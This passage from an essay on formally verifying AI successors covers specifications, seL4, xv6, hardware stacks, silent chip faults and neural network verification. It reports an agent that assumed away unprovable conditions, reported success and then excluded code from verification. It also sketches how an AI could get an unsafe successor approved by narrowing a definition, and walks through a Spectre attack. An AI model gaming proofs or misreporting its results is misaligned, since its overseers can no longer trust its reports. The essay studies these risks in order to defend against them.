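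Experiments on AI-written specifications suggest that this problem is widespread. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested language models by giving them a written requirement and a program that violated it. In only about a quarter of cases, the models produced a usable specification that matched the requirement. When a faulty program passed verification, it was usually because the model had specified what the program did instead of what it should have done.

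*SWE-Proof* (2026) tested AI agents on real software problems and found that asking them to write a specification and prove their solution against it did not help. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the success rate rose from 85% to between 94% and 96%. Experts who reviewed AI-written research for *FormalTCS* (2026) had to revise 31% of the formal theorem statements but only 15% of the formal proofs. AI systems seem better at proving a given statement than at choosing the right one, perhaps because a checker can correct only their proofs.

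Verified programs can fail because of honest mistakes, but an agent can also change what it has to prove. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some conditions, it inserted instructions to assume them and reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp banned it. The agent then began to exclude parts of the code from verification. Philipp could not simply ban exclusions, because some code has a legitimate reason to be outside the proof.

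When Claude weakened an intermediate statement in the CertiCoq proof, the final theorem exposed the change. If the AI also chooses the final theorem, nothing after it can expose a change there. An AI could then get an unsafe successor approved without exploiting a bug in the kernel. It could define "network connection" to exclude one kind of connection, then give a valid proof that the successor never opens a "network connection", which every checker, including con-leche, would be right to accept.

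Other AI systems can help review specifications. *claimcheck* (2026) has one model translate a formal specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, so that the model can't fill gaps with what it expects to find. But AI reviewers make mistakes. According to figures that Mickus and Petkevičius cite, 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weakened ones it should have rejected. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes but approved only 52.4% of the correct statements. The second kind of reviewer is better for a gate, since a wrong rejection only causes delay. Even a strict reviewer may share the specification author's misunderstanding if both are built on the same model.

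If each AI in a chain of successors writes the specification for the next, small changes could also add up until the hundredth specification permits things that the first forbade. People could guard against this by keeping the original specification and requiring a proof that each new one implies it. This works only until a new design needs new definitions, which people have to judge for themselves.

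### How much people have to read

The standard reply is that people can check the translation because there is so little to read. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that "checking a translation is dramatically cheaper than checking a proof". Nobody can read all of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem itself takes one line.

Readers of a large proof need to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which software can list. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that a strange or trivial intermediate result does no harm if the kernel accepts the complete proof and the final statement is right. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced what the statement of an OpenAI geometry theorem depends on and found that 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations determined its meaning. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that links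 each assumption of a Lean theorem to the sentence it came from, so that a paper's author can confirm each one without reading the 26,000 lines of Lean.

A one-line theorem statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, contains all the definitions needed to state Fermat's Last Theorem, and experts have checked them, but other theorems need new definitions.

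| Statement | What people must read beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line |
| OpenAI's geometry theorem | 24 declarations |
| Classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry | More than 10,000 lines |

A careless reader can miss a discrepancy even in just 24 declarations. The paper's geometry theorem requires a two-dimensional object, but the Lean version omits that requirement, as OpenAI had said in its notes. According to Shen and colleagues, an AI reviewer with access to the whole project concentrated on the proof and reported that the Lean statement matched the paper's.

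Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that they are correct. This is reasonable for a classification, because if someone defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would usually be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The same argument fails for a theorem that a system never does anything harmful, because leaving something out of the definition of harm makes that theorem easier to prove.

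A few kinds of statements about programs can be short. Some compare two things that already have exact definitions, such as a file before compression and after decompression, or a program before and after compilation. Others forbid one narrow kind of event, such as reading past the end of an array. A joint proof about several layers of a system can also leave people less to read, because they no longer need to read the specifications between the layers.

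A full specification of SSH, by contrast, has to reproduce a long technical standard. AI help also becomes less reliable at that length. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking software, the AI sometimes silently dropped sections once the specification grew past a few pages. A specification for a general-purpose successor would also have to define the machine it runs on, the people it deals with and what counts as harm. If the successor is a neural network, even describing its behaviour exactly is difficult.

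A short statement can also be hard to judge. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture fits on one line, but many readers would miss the problem with subtraction. Trying the statement on an example works better than reading it, because 3 + 3 is obviously not 20. People could test a successor's specification the same way, by writing down behaviours they would refuse to accept and having a computer confirm that the specification excludes each one.

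*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concludes that people should now focus their attention on specifications. This is more worthwhile in a long chain of successors if the definitions stay the same, because people can spend years reading and testing them and every later generation benefits. Whenever the definitions change, people must redo part of that work, and the AI that proposed the change has another chance to leave something out.

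## Systems proved down to the processor design

The failures in lean-zip and the three distributed systems came mostly from unverified code around or beneath the verified program. One remedy is to verify those layers too. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code. This kind of kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, controls which programs can use the processor, memory and devices. Anyone who wanted to confine an untrusted successor to one part of a computer would depend on an operating-system kernel to do it.

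### The seL4 kernel and its assumptions

One proof shows that under seL4's specification, a program can't change data without permission, interfere with other programs' resources or learn their secrets. Another shows that the C code behaves as the specification requires. On some processors, translation validation extends this result to the machine code, so people don't have to trust the compiler (microkerneldude, *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code*, 2021). This step relies partly on automated solvers. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they give less assurance than Isabelle, which checked the other proofs.

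The seL4 developers report no functional defects in the verified code since they finished the correctness proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The proofs seem to have worked, so the remaining risk is mostly in what they assume. The developers publish those assumptions:

| Subject | What people still trust |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel |
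| Boot code | About 1,200 lines that run before the proof begins to apply |
| Hardware | The processor works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, so they don't affect what the kernel does |
| Virtual memory | The developers found every condition that keeps the kernel's own memory behaving normally |
| Devices that access memory directly | They are absent, or they never overwrite the kernel |
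| Side channels (secrecy proof only) | The hardware model includes every way information can leak |

Of the last assumption, the developers write, "We know this not to be the case."

The assumption about devices matters for AI because accelerators, the chips that run most large AI models, normally access memory directly. A developer explains on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel can't enforce this assumption, so whoever builds a system has to check it. Without extra hardware to restrict such devices, a faulty accelerator driver could overwrite seL4 without contradicting any of its theorems.

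### An operating system verified with AI agents

Proofs can replace several of these assumptions. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in 102 days. Their theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel and covers the boot code, assembly code, address translation, direct memory access by the disk, and power failures at any moment. It also covers a few ordinary programs, so if a user types "echo hello world", the console can show only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors.

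The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. Rocq checked the proofs. The two have since ported the whole development to Lean, which makes it much less likely that a flaw in Rocq's proof checker explains the result.

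The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical model of RISC-V processors. The bug in the model is more worrying, because the model is part of the trusted base and nothing beneath it in the proof would reveal a mistake. The theorem doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another, or that the system ever produces output. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that people can easily check the output by running the system.

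### Meltdown and Spectre

A correct model of what each instruction does can still omit how the processor carries it out. Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are much faster than main memory. They also use *speculative execution*. When a program checks a condition, the processor predicts the outcome and starts executing the instructions that would follow. If the prediction was wrong, it discards their results.

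In 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks called Meltdown and Spectre. Both exploit the traces that discarded instructions leave in places such as the cache, as Nwabueze (2026), in *Towards Verifying Correctness and Timing Properties for Out-of-Order Machines*, explains. A typical Spectre attack has five steps:

1. A program checks that a requested position is inside a list of 100 items before it reads that item. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed.
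2. The attacker requests a position far outside the list, where the memory contains a secret byte.
3. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret byte. The program's next instruction uses that byte to select one of 256 other memory locations, and the processor reads that location too.
4. The check fails and the processor discards both results, but the selected location is still in the cache.
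5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 locations. The fastest one reveals the secret.

In these attacks, every instruction gave the result specified in the processor's manual. A proof that the program never reads outside its list would still hold, because it describes a model without caches or speculation. The attacks did not contradict seL4's secrecy theorem either. NICTA, the Australian research centre whose staff developed seL4, had already stated in slides (2013) that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels".

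seL4's developers have since added a defence called *time protection*, which Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, describes. Suppose programs S and T take turns on one processor. S can fill the cache, wait for T to run and then time its own reads. A slow read shows that T used the corresponding part of memory. Time protection divides the outer caches between the programs. Each time the kernel switches programs, it also resets the caches and other hidden state inside the processor core, then waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the reset reveals nothing.

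Researchers have tested time protection on ARM and x86 processors and moved it to RISC-V with modified hardware, but the proof that it works was still unfinished in June 2026. seL4's existing correctness proof isn't enough, because two programs can behave identically but use different memory addresses, and the addresses affect the cache. Even after proving that one program stays within its own share of memory, researchers must also prove it for the C code that behaves the same way. Liang (2025) works on this gap in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*.

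One-way communication, in which a confined successor receives data from another program but sends nothing back, is harder still. If the two share memory, the successor's reads can push data out of the cache, and the other program can detect this. Sison reports that the software remedies were slow, wasted cache space or still leaked, so the team now uses hardware that can clear one part of the cache at a time.

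### Software and processor in one theorem

The seL4 and xv6 proofs assume that the processor works correctly. Some smaller projects also verify the processor's design and run it on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to act as almost any circuit.

*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) presents a verified controller that switches a lightbulb on and off over a network. It represents the application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor in Rocq as one mathematical object, with one proof of correctness. In the talk *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter (2020) explain that they first ran the verified software on ordinary hardware and ordinary software on the verified hardware, and both combinations worked. This was a useful test of whether their formal description of the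 processor's instructions matched the one other engineers use.

A later system opens a Lego garage door when it receives a message signed with the owner's private key. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) proved the software correct but ran it on an ordinary microcontroller. They also proved an upper bound on the software's memory use, so the proof doesn't need CakeML's exception for programs that run out of memory.

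The CakeML team designed a processor called Silver for their compiler, which can compile itself. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) proves a single theorem for each of several programs, including a sorting program, a proof checker and the compiler. Each theorem links the program's specification to a description of the processor in Verilog, a standard language for circuit designs.

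| System | What one theorem covers | Size | Where the proof stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | Kernel and a few programs | 8,725 machine instructions in the kernel | Models of RISC-V, memory and devices |
| Lightbulb controller | Application, drivers, compiler and processor design | One lightbulb, with a four-stage RISC-V processor | Circuit description, before other tools turn it into hardware |
| Garage-door opener | Application, cryptography and networking, down to machine code | One bit of changing state | The microcontroller |
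| CakeML on Silver | Application, system calls, machine code and processor design | Programs as large as the CakeML compiler, on a very simple processor | Verilog, before other tools turn it into hardware |

*Building Verified Hardware and Verified Stacks in HOL* (Lööw, 2021) describes the first attempt to run the CakeML compiler on Silver. Until then, the team had run only a tiny test program, which revealed small problems in the unverified scripts that loaded programs and printed text. Lööw left the compiler running overnight and expected to find an inexplicable error in the morning, but it had produced exactly the right machine code.

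Some earlier programs had stopped as soon as they started because the memory layout was slightly wrong. This didn't violate the compiler's theorem, which allows a program to stop early if it runs out of memory. The same exception also covered failed startup checks, so the team changed the compiler to make programs continue with default settings when those checks fail.

### Why the middle specifications stop mattering

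The lightbulb system needs definitions of its programming language, the processor's instructions and the circuit language. Definitions like these can be far longer than the specification of the program itself. Chlipala argues in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that proving the layers together means people have to trust fewer specifications, even though each layer has its own.

Chlipala's example is a program and a compiler that rely on different definitions of what happens when the program reads item 101 of a 100-item list. Suppose the program controls a door. For request i, it reads entry i from a list of 100 permissions, then refuses the request if i is more than 100. The programmer proves the program correct using a definition of the language in which reading past the end of the list gives a harmless zero. In the compiler's definition, such a read is undefined behaviour, so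 the compiler may treat it as impossible. Since the program has already read entry i, the compiler can treat i as at most 100 and delete the refusal as unnecessary. The program then no longer refuses request 101, and the door may open. The proofs of the program and the compiler are both valid, but they use different definitions of the same language.

Anyone who tried to combine the two proofs would discover the mistake. The compiler's theorem applies only to programs that never read past the end of a list, and nobody can prove that about the door program because it can read past the end of one.

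If the proofs do combine, the language definition no longer has to be right. Let A be the description of the hardware, B the claim that programs run as the language definition requires, and C the claim that the door opens only for permitted requests. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, even if the language definition contains mistakes. Only the top and bottom specifications and the proof assistant remain in the trusted base. Lööw reaches the same conclusion and adds that the number of layers in between makes no difference.

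The CakeML compiler's theorem assumed that the machine was in a suitable state before the program started. When Lööw and colleagues tried to prove this about the Silver processor, they found that some of the assumption's requirements about where data sits in memory contradicted each other. Taken literally, the published theorem applied to no machine. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it before they tried to connect the theorem to a processor.

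In a chain of successors, the compiler and the processor design therefore no longer need their own terms in the sum of risks. A mistake in either could break the top guarantee only if the proof checker accepted an invalid proof. This benefit depends on proving everything in one formal system. seL4's proof about machine code instead combines results from several tools, so people also have to trust that the tools' definitions of C match.

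### Errors that a joint proof lets through

A joint proof guarantees only what its top theorem states. Chlipala acknowledges that the middle specifications may still have serious flaws in other respects. Suppose the top theorem for a device that signs messages requires only correct signatures, and the definition of the processor's instructions specifies the product of a multiplication but not how long it takes. On some processors, such as the ARM Cortex-M3, multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others. If the device multiplies numbers that depend on its secret key, an attacker can learn about the key by timing the replies. The proofs would still combine, because no layer needs information about timing.

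The same can happen with whether a system does anything at all. Bourgeat (2023), in *Specification and verification of sequential machines in rule-based hardware languages*, proves that a family of processors never gives a wrong result, but notes that a processor that freezes or never starts also satisfies the theorem. If the top specification required a successor to shut down on command, the processor proof would be too weak to combine with it, and people would discover the gap. If it only listed forbidden actions, the proofs would combine, and the processor could still freeze during a shutdown.

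Silver's theorem guarantees that the processor will eventually carry out any given number of instructions, but it sets no limit on how many clock cycles this takes. A specification that required shutdown within a million instructions would therefore not guarantee shutdown within any particular time.

### Proving that timing leaks nothing

The natural response is to include timing in the top theorem. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) does this for hardware security modules, small computers that store a secret and answer requests from a larger machine. One module, which signs certificates, has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog. Its specification has only 40 lines, and none of the operations in it reveals the signing key. Athalye proves that the whole device, down to the signals on its wires in every clock cycle, leaks nothing more than this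 specification allows.

Roughly, the proof compares the device with an imitation that doesn't contain the key and can only query the specification. If the imitation can produce the same signals in the same clock cycles, the signals reveal nothing beyond the specification's answers. If signing took longer for some keys, the imitation couldn't match the timing, and the proof would fail.

This is why such a short specification is enough. Nobody has to list the possible leaks, so the theorem also covers timing leaks that nobody has thought of, whether they come from the code, the compiler or the processor. For example, the compiler Clang once added a timing leak to carefully written code for the encryption scheme Kyber. But the theorem covers only what appears on the device's wires, so an attacker who measured the device's power use might still learn something.

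Athalye's devices use small embedded processors. Most fast processors execute instructions out of order, as soon as the necessary data is ready, and often speculatively. Researchers on the earlier Verisoft project included an out-of-order processor, VAMP, in a verified stack, but according to Lööw and colleagues, they didn't verify it down to Verilog. In a May 2026 thesis, Nwabueze aims to prove both correctness and timing for an out-of-order processor at the circuit level.

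Nwabueze calls the work a first step. The thesis proves that one multiplier, whose speed varies, doesn't leak secrets through its timing, and that one ring buffer, a kind of queue, works correctly. The two proofs use different circuit languages, so they haven't yet been combined into one. The planned processor delays every speculative memory read and write to make timing easier to reason about. This removes the cache traces that Spectre depends on, but also much of the speed that speculation provides. Nwabueze says the design isn't meant for production.

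### The distance to a datacentre accelerator

None of these projects includes an AI accelerator. Silver carries out one instruction at a time and has only integer arithmetic. A datacentre accelerator performs many thousands of floating-point operations at once and constantly exchanges data with its memory, a host computer and other accelerators. Lööw expects that even a multicore processor would mean revisiting almost every layer of the CakeML stack. Manufacturers also keep most of their designs secret, so outsiders couldn't attempt a proof without their help.

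AI agents in the xv6 project wrote 1.6 million lines of proof in a few months, which suggests that AI could do much of the work. But they started with an official model of the processor, and few if any accelerators have a public model like that. Someone would first have to write one and test it against real chips.

A safety gate could use a verified stack much sooner, because only the proof checker has to run on it. Lööw and colleagues have already run a proof checker on Silver. The main obstacle is speed. Compiling a one-line program took about four hours on Silver and two to three seconds on an Intel processor, a slowdown of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times. Con-ron checks Mathlib in a little under ten minutes on an ordinary computer. With the same slowdown and enough memory, a similar checker would take at least a month on Silver, which might be acceptable for one proof per generation. The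 successor itself would still have to run on accelerators whose designs nobody has proved correct.

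## Chips that do not do what their specification says

Proving an accelerator's design correct would not show that any particular accelerator works. The proof is about a circuit description, from which a factory makes many physical copies. Each copy has billions of tiny parts, and one defective part can make it give wrong answers that the other copies don't.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor that got some calculations wrong. Meta compresses files that nobody is reading, and a program checks that a file's size is above zero before decompressing it. Some files were going missing, and engineers traced the losses to core 59 of one processor. (A core is a part of a processor that can run a program by itself.) That core always calculated 1.1 to the power 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156, although it calculated 1.1 to the power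 52 correctly. Because of such errors, the program treated some files as empty and skipped them.

Core 59 did not match the processor's design, so a proof that the design always multiplies correctly could still have been valid. Engineers call it *silent data corruption* when a faulty chip gives a wrong result and raises no error.

### Design errors, defects and disturbed memory

A design error affects every copy of a chip. In 1994, users found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly because a table in its division circuit lacked five entries. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, and Intel set aside $475 million to deal with the problem. Proofs work well against such errors because a correct specification of division rules them out. Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, later verified floating-point calculations at Intel. But chipmakers still sell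 processors with design errors and publish lists of the known ones. The Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities also affected whole designs.

Manufacturing defects and ageing affect individual chips. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog about processor design, some faulty chips in large datacentres were defective from the start but passed the factory's tests. Others became defective with age or had slightly different timing from other copies. No proof about the circuit description can rule out these faults, because good and bad chips share the same description.

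A program can also corrupt a computer's memory just by reading it. A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. If a program repeatedly reads the same row of cells, neighbouring rows can lose charge and some of their bits can flip, even if those rows belong to another program. In 2015, researchers at Google used this effect to let an ordinary program take control of a computer. seL4's theorems do not rule out such an attack, because they assume that the hardware works.

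A neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are also stored in memory. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto induced bit flips in a graphics card's memory and showed that a single flip could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

One bit can do so much damage because it may be part of the exponent, which sets a number's size. In bfloat16, a common format for AI models, eight of the 16 bits hold the exponent. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping exponent bit j, numbered from 0 to 7, multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^j). Flipping bit 0 only doubles or halves the number, but flipping bit 7 changes it by a factor of 2^128. A weight of 0.01 would then become about 3.4 × 10^36 and overwhelm the other numbers in the calculation.

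The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each piece of data so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Nvidia recommended switching it on after the Toronto attack, although it slows the chip somewhat and takes up some memory. Three or more flips in one piece of data can go undetected. It also protects only stored data. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about two language models, points out that it doesn't cover a chip's arithmetic circuits. If those circuits produce a wrong number, the memory stores it with extra bits that match it, so the hardware detects no error.

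### How common faulty processors are

In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Govindaraju and colleagues at Google reported processor errors that manufacturing tests had missed. Most software is written as if a core either works or stops, but these cores kept running and gave wrong results. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines, and Meta found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Neither company gave an exact rate.

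Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, did give one. Over 32 months, they ran 633 test programs on more than a million processors in Alibaba's datacentres. They found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, all confirmed by the manufacturer. If faults are independent, the chance that a fleet of 10,000 processors contains at least one faulty one is

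1 − (1 − 0.000361)^10,000 ≈ 97%

The 97% chance of at least one faulty processor is for an unscreened fleet of 10,000. Alibaba caught 3.262 of the 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000 before it put them into service, and the other 0.348 later. At this lower rate of 0.348, the chance for 10,000 screened processors is about 29%. It rises to 97% for a fleet of 100,000, or for a chain of ten successors that each run on 10,000 new processors. If processors from the same batch tend to share a weakness, as Wang and colleagues suspect, some fleets will have no faulty processors and others will have many.

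AI accelerators seem to be worse. Meta (2025) reported about one silent fault per thousand devices and attributed the rate to denser circuits. Chipmakers had previously reduced bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays to about one per million devices. At Meta's rate, a successor running on 10,000 accelerators would have about ten faulty ones.

### Why tests miss them

Some faults appear only under particular conditions. One of Alibaba's processors failed one test only above 59°C, which is within its normal range. Days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. Another processor had a core that failed only when the other cores were busy. The cores shared cooling, though not the faulty part, so the busy cores made the faulty one hotter.

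Other faults, like the one on core 59, appear only with certain data, and nobody can test a processor on every possible number. Chips can also wear out after working correctly for months. One of Meta's testing systems takes 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines, so a chip that fails just after a test could give wrong results for weeks unless another system catches it.

Hardware faults can be hard even to recognise. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes seemingly impossible crashes in a data service behind ChatGPT. In some, the register that tracks a program's working memory was off by eight bytes, though no instruction in the program could have caused this. OpenAI's engineers initially ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine.

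OpenAI's engineers had ChatGPT write a script to sort a year's crash records, which revealed two unrelated problems. One was an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library, and the other was a single physical machine whose processor miscalculated. Several weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce the hardware fault, but that type of crash stopped once OpenAI removed the machine, which is strong but indirect evidence that the machine was at fault. The engineers had crash records to study, but a processor that gives a plausible wrong answer leaves none.

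### Faults while training AI models

Training a large model exposes it to these faults for weeks on thousands of chips, and each step builds on the results of the last. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption. Google estimated that such faults would affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. These figures cannot include faults that no one noticed or expected.

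Later reports describe similar problems. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traces sudden jumps in the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, to one faulty chip. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a defective machine that had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier training runs, because the numbers inside those models were smaller.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied how much harm such faults do. They took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, though some had worked correctly at first. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. The healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair had to come from a fault.

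When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on every machine, but the weights on the faulty ones gradually drifted away from the correct values. On one machine, the drift began only after 450 steps. They also trained an existing model further on sets of test questions. Most of the resulting models did about as well as the healthy machine's model and disagreed with it no more than a model that had seen the same data in a different order. But one faulty machine caused a jump in the loss near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and its model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right.

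A normal loss is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Xia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by inserting errors into two small language models. The errors that did the most lasting damage affected the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to, and they barely changed the loss at the time. Doing those calculations twice and monitoring the rest kept training close to normal on two larger models, and increased the running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. But this method assumes that a fault will not affect both calculations in the same way, and Core 59 would have given the same wrong answer twice.

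How much these faults matter to a successor's guarantee depends on what was proved. A proof about the finished weights applies even if a faulty chip corrupted some of them during training, but a proof that a training method always produces a safe model would not cover a run in which a chip departed from that method.

### Checking a proof on several machines

People can check a successor's proof as many times as they like before switching the successor on. At Alibaba's rate for unscreened processors, the chance that randomly chosen machines all have a faulty processor is about one in 8 million for two machines and about one in 21 billion for three. For a false proof to be accepted, every faulty processor would also have to go wrong at a point that turned a rejection into an acceptance.

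A single machine can make such a mistake. When core 59 gave a file size of zero, the program skipped the file. A checker could likewise stop early and report success if it wrongly calculated that no proof steps remained. Checkers work mainly with whole numbers and comparisons, where errors tend to be large. In the faulty processors that Wang and colleagues examined, 40% of errors in 32-bit whole numbers changed the value by more than 100%, while 99.9% of errors in double-precision floating-point numbers changed it by less than 0.02%.

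Multiplying the chances makes more sense here than it did for bugs in proof checkers, because an AI would not normally know which machines people will choose or what defects those machines have. But it could read the chipmakers' lists of design errors and write a proof that triggers one of them. Every chip of that design would make the same mistake.

| Cause | What it affects | Value of a second machine |
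|---|---|---|
| Design error | Every chip of one design | High if its processor has a different design, otherwise none |
| Manufacturing defect or ageing | Individual chips, sometimes a batch | High, especially if it comes from another batch |
| Disturbed memory | Machines with vulnerable memory | High against accidents, lower against an attacker who can run programs on both |

The checks also have to be separate from the start. If one faulty machine compiles the checker and people copy the result to ten others, all ten could repeat its mistake. People should compile the checker on several machines and compare the files, as in Wheeler's test for back doors. Each machine should also start from the original proof file. Wang and colleagues warn that checksums, short codes used to detect damaged files, don't help if a processor corrupts the data before it calculates the code.

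These precautions make random faults one of the smallest risks in the chain. With a checker as fast as con-ron, even dozens of repetitions would take little time.

### Running a successor on imperfect chips

A proof can be checked again later, but a successor in use has to behave correctly at every moment on whatever chips it has, because one wrong result may lead to an action that nobody can undo. Even if a program has correctly checked a billion times that an action is permitted, a chip fault can make the next check wrong. Meta warns that silent faults can make a running model bypass privacy and integrity rules.

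The standard remedy is redundancy, which means doing the same calculation on several chips. With two chips, a disagreement shows that there is a fault but not which chip has it, so the system has to stop or try again. With three chips, the system can take a majority vote and continue. If each chip independently has a one in 10,000 chance of an error at a given step, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is about three in 100 million.

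This calculation also assumes that all three chips receive the same input, that the part that counts the votes works, and that the chips fail independently. Three cores of one processor may not fail independently. In about half of the faulty processors at Alibaba, the defect affected every core.

Voting is harder with neural networks because chips with different designs often round numbers differently, so working copies of a model may disagree slightly. People could use identical chips and require identical answers, but then a design error could affect all the copies. They could instead use different chips and ignore small differences, but this would hide small faults.

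Redundancy is also expensive, so Wang and colleagues consider it suitable only for a few critical applications. Running three copies of a huge model would take three times as many accelerators. It would cost far less to run three copies of a small program that monitors the model and can shut it down, but this would not prevent faults in the model itself.

Meta limits the extra computation in training by repeating only randomly chosen steps on other machines and stopping if the results differ. If it repeated 1% of steps, it would have about a 95% chance of catching a defective chip that corrupted 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one that corrupted a single step. This may be good enough for training, because people can go back to an earlier copy of the weights. It is much less useful for a running system that could do serious harm in a single step.

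Operators can also make faults rarer. Wang and colleagues built a system that concentrates on the tests most likely to find faults and slows a processor when it gets too hot. It found more of the known faults than Alibaba's usual tests and cut a round of testing from ten and a half hours to about one. In trials lasting hours, it also prevented the faults that appear only at high temperatures, but no such system can guarantee that a chip will never fail.

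### Putting faults into the specification

A proof can cover faulty hardware if the specification includes a *fault model*, which states what kinds of faults may occur and how many. The proof then shows that the system stays safe as long as the faults stay within those limits.

In the earlier tank example, the limit was 100 units of pressure, and the controller shut the inlet at 90 to stop a rise of up to 5 units per step. Suppose the fault model allows the controller's chip to make one wrong decision:

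1. If the pressure starts below 90, it stays below 95 as long as every decision is correct.
2. At worst, the chip leaves the inlet open once when it should be shut, and the pressure rises by up to 5 more units.
3. The pressure is still below 100, and the remaining decisions are correct, so it never reaches the limit.

A second wrong decision could take the pressure to nearly 105. The proof therefore covers a single random bit flip, but not a defect like the one on core 59. If the chip always got the comparison with 90 wrong, it would leave the inlet open at every step. The theorem would still be true, but its fault model would not describe the chip.

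No proof can show that a fault model is realistic, so models have to be checked against measurements, which already contradict some common ones. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers often assume that every bit is equally likely to flip, that flips are independent and that several at once are unlikely. But the faulty processors at Alibaba tended to flip the same bits repeatedly, and sometimes flipped two or more at a time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors in more than three million hours of graphics chip simulations. A design proved safe against any single flipped bit could therefore fail on many real defects.

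A broader fault model is safer. For example, it could allow one of three chips to return any answer at any time. This would cover all the defects described here, as long as they affected only that chip. The proof would no longer depend on which bits flip, but it would still depend on the other two chips working.

People would also have to justify the fault model again for each successor that runs on new chips. Among Alibaba's processors, fault rates ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 across nine designs. Newer designs were not consistently more reliable, so a low fault rate in one generation of chips is weak evidence about the next.

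## When the successor is a neural network

Even on perfect chips, a successor would be very hard to verify if it were a neural network, as today's leading AI systems are. A network consists of a short program, which mostly multiplies and adds, and a huge list of weights learned in training. People can prove that the program multiplies and adds correctly, but they learn almost nothing from this about how the network will behave, because that depends on the weights. Nobody wrote the weights, and people can't read them as they would a sorting routine, where each line has a purpose they can use in a proof.

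It is also unclear what to prove. Two clauses are enough to specify sorting, but there is no accepted formula for "safe", or even for "this picture shows a pedestrian". Researchers who verify neural networks have therefore concentrated on properties they can express as formulas.

### What network verifiers prove

Researchers who verify neural networks most often study *local robustness*. Suppose a network correctly labels a picture as a stop sign. It is locally robust at that picture if it gives the same label to every picture whose colour values each differ from the original's by no more than some small amount. There are far too many such pictures to test one by one, so a proof is useful.

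But robustness is a weak property, since a network that called everything a stop sign would be perfectly robust. A proof also covers only small changes to one picture, so it does not apply to the same sign photographed from another angle. For a language model, robustness may not be desirable. "Delete the files" and "Don't delete the files" differ by one word, and a successor should respond to them differently.

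Most verifiers calculate limits on what each part of the network can output. A *neuron* multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example that leaves out the last step. Two inputs, a and b, can each be anything from −1 to 1.

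1. One neuron calculates a + b, which lies between −2 and 2.
2. Another calculates a − b, which also lies between −2 and 2.
3. A third neuron adds these two results. A simple verifier concludes that the total lies between −4 and 4.
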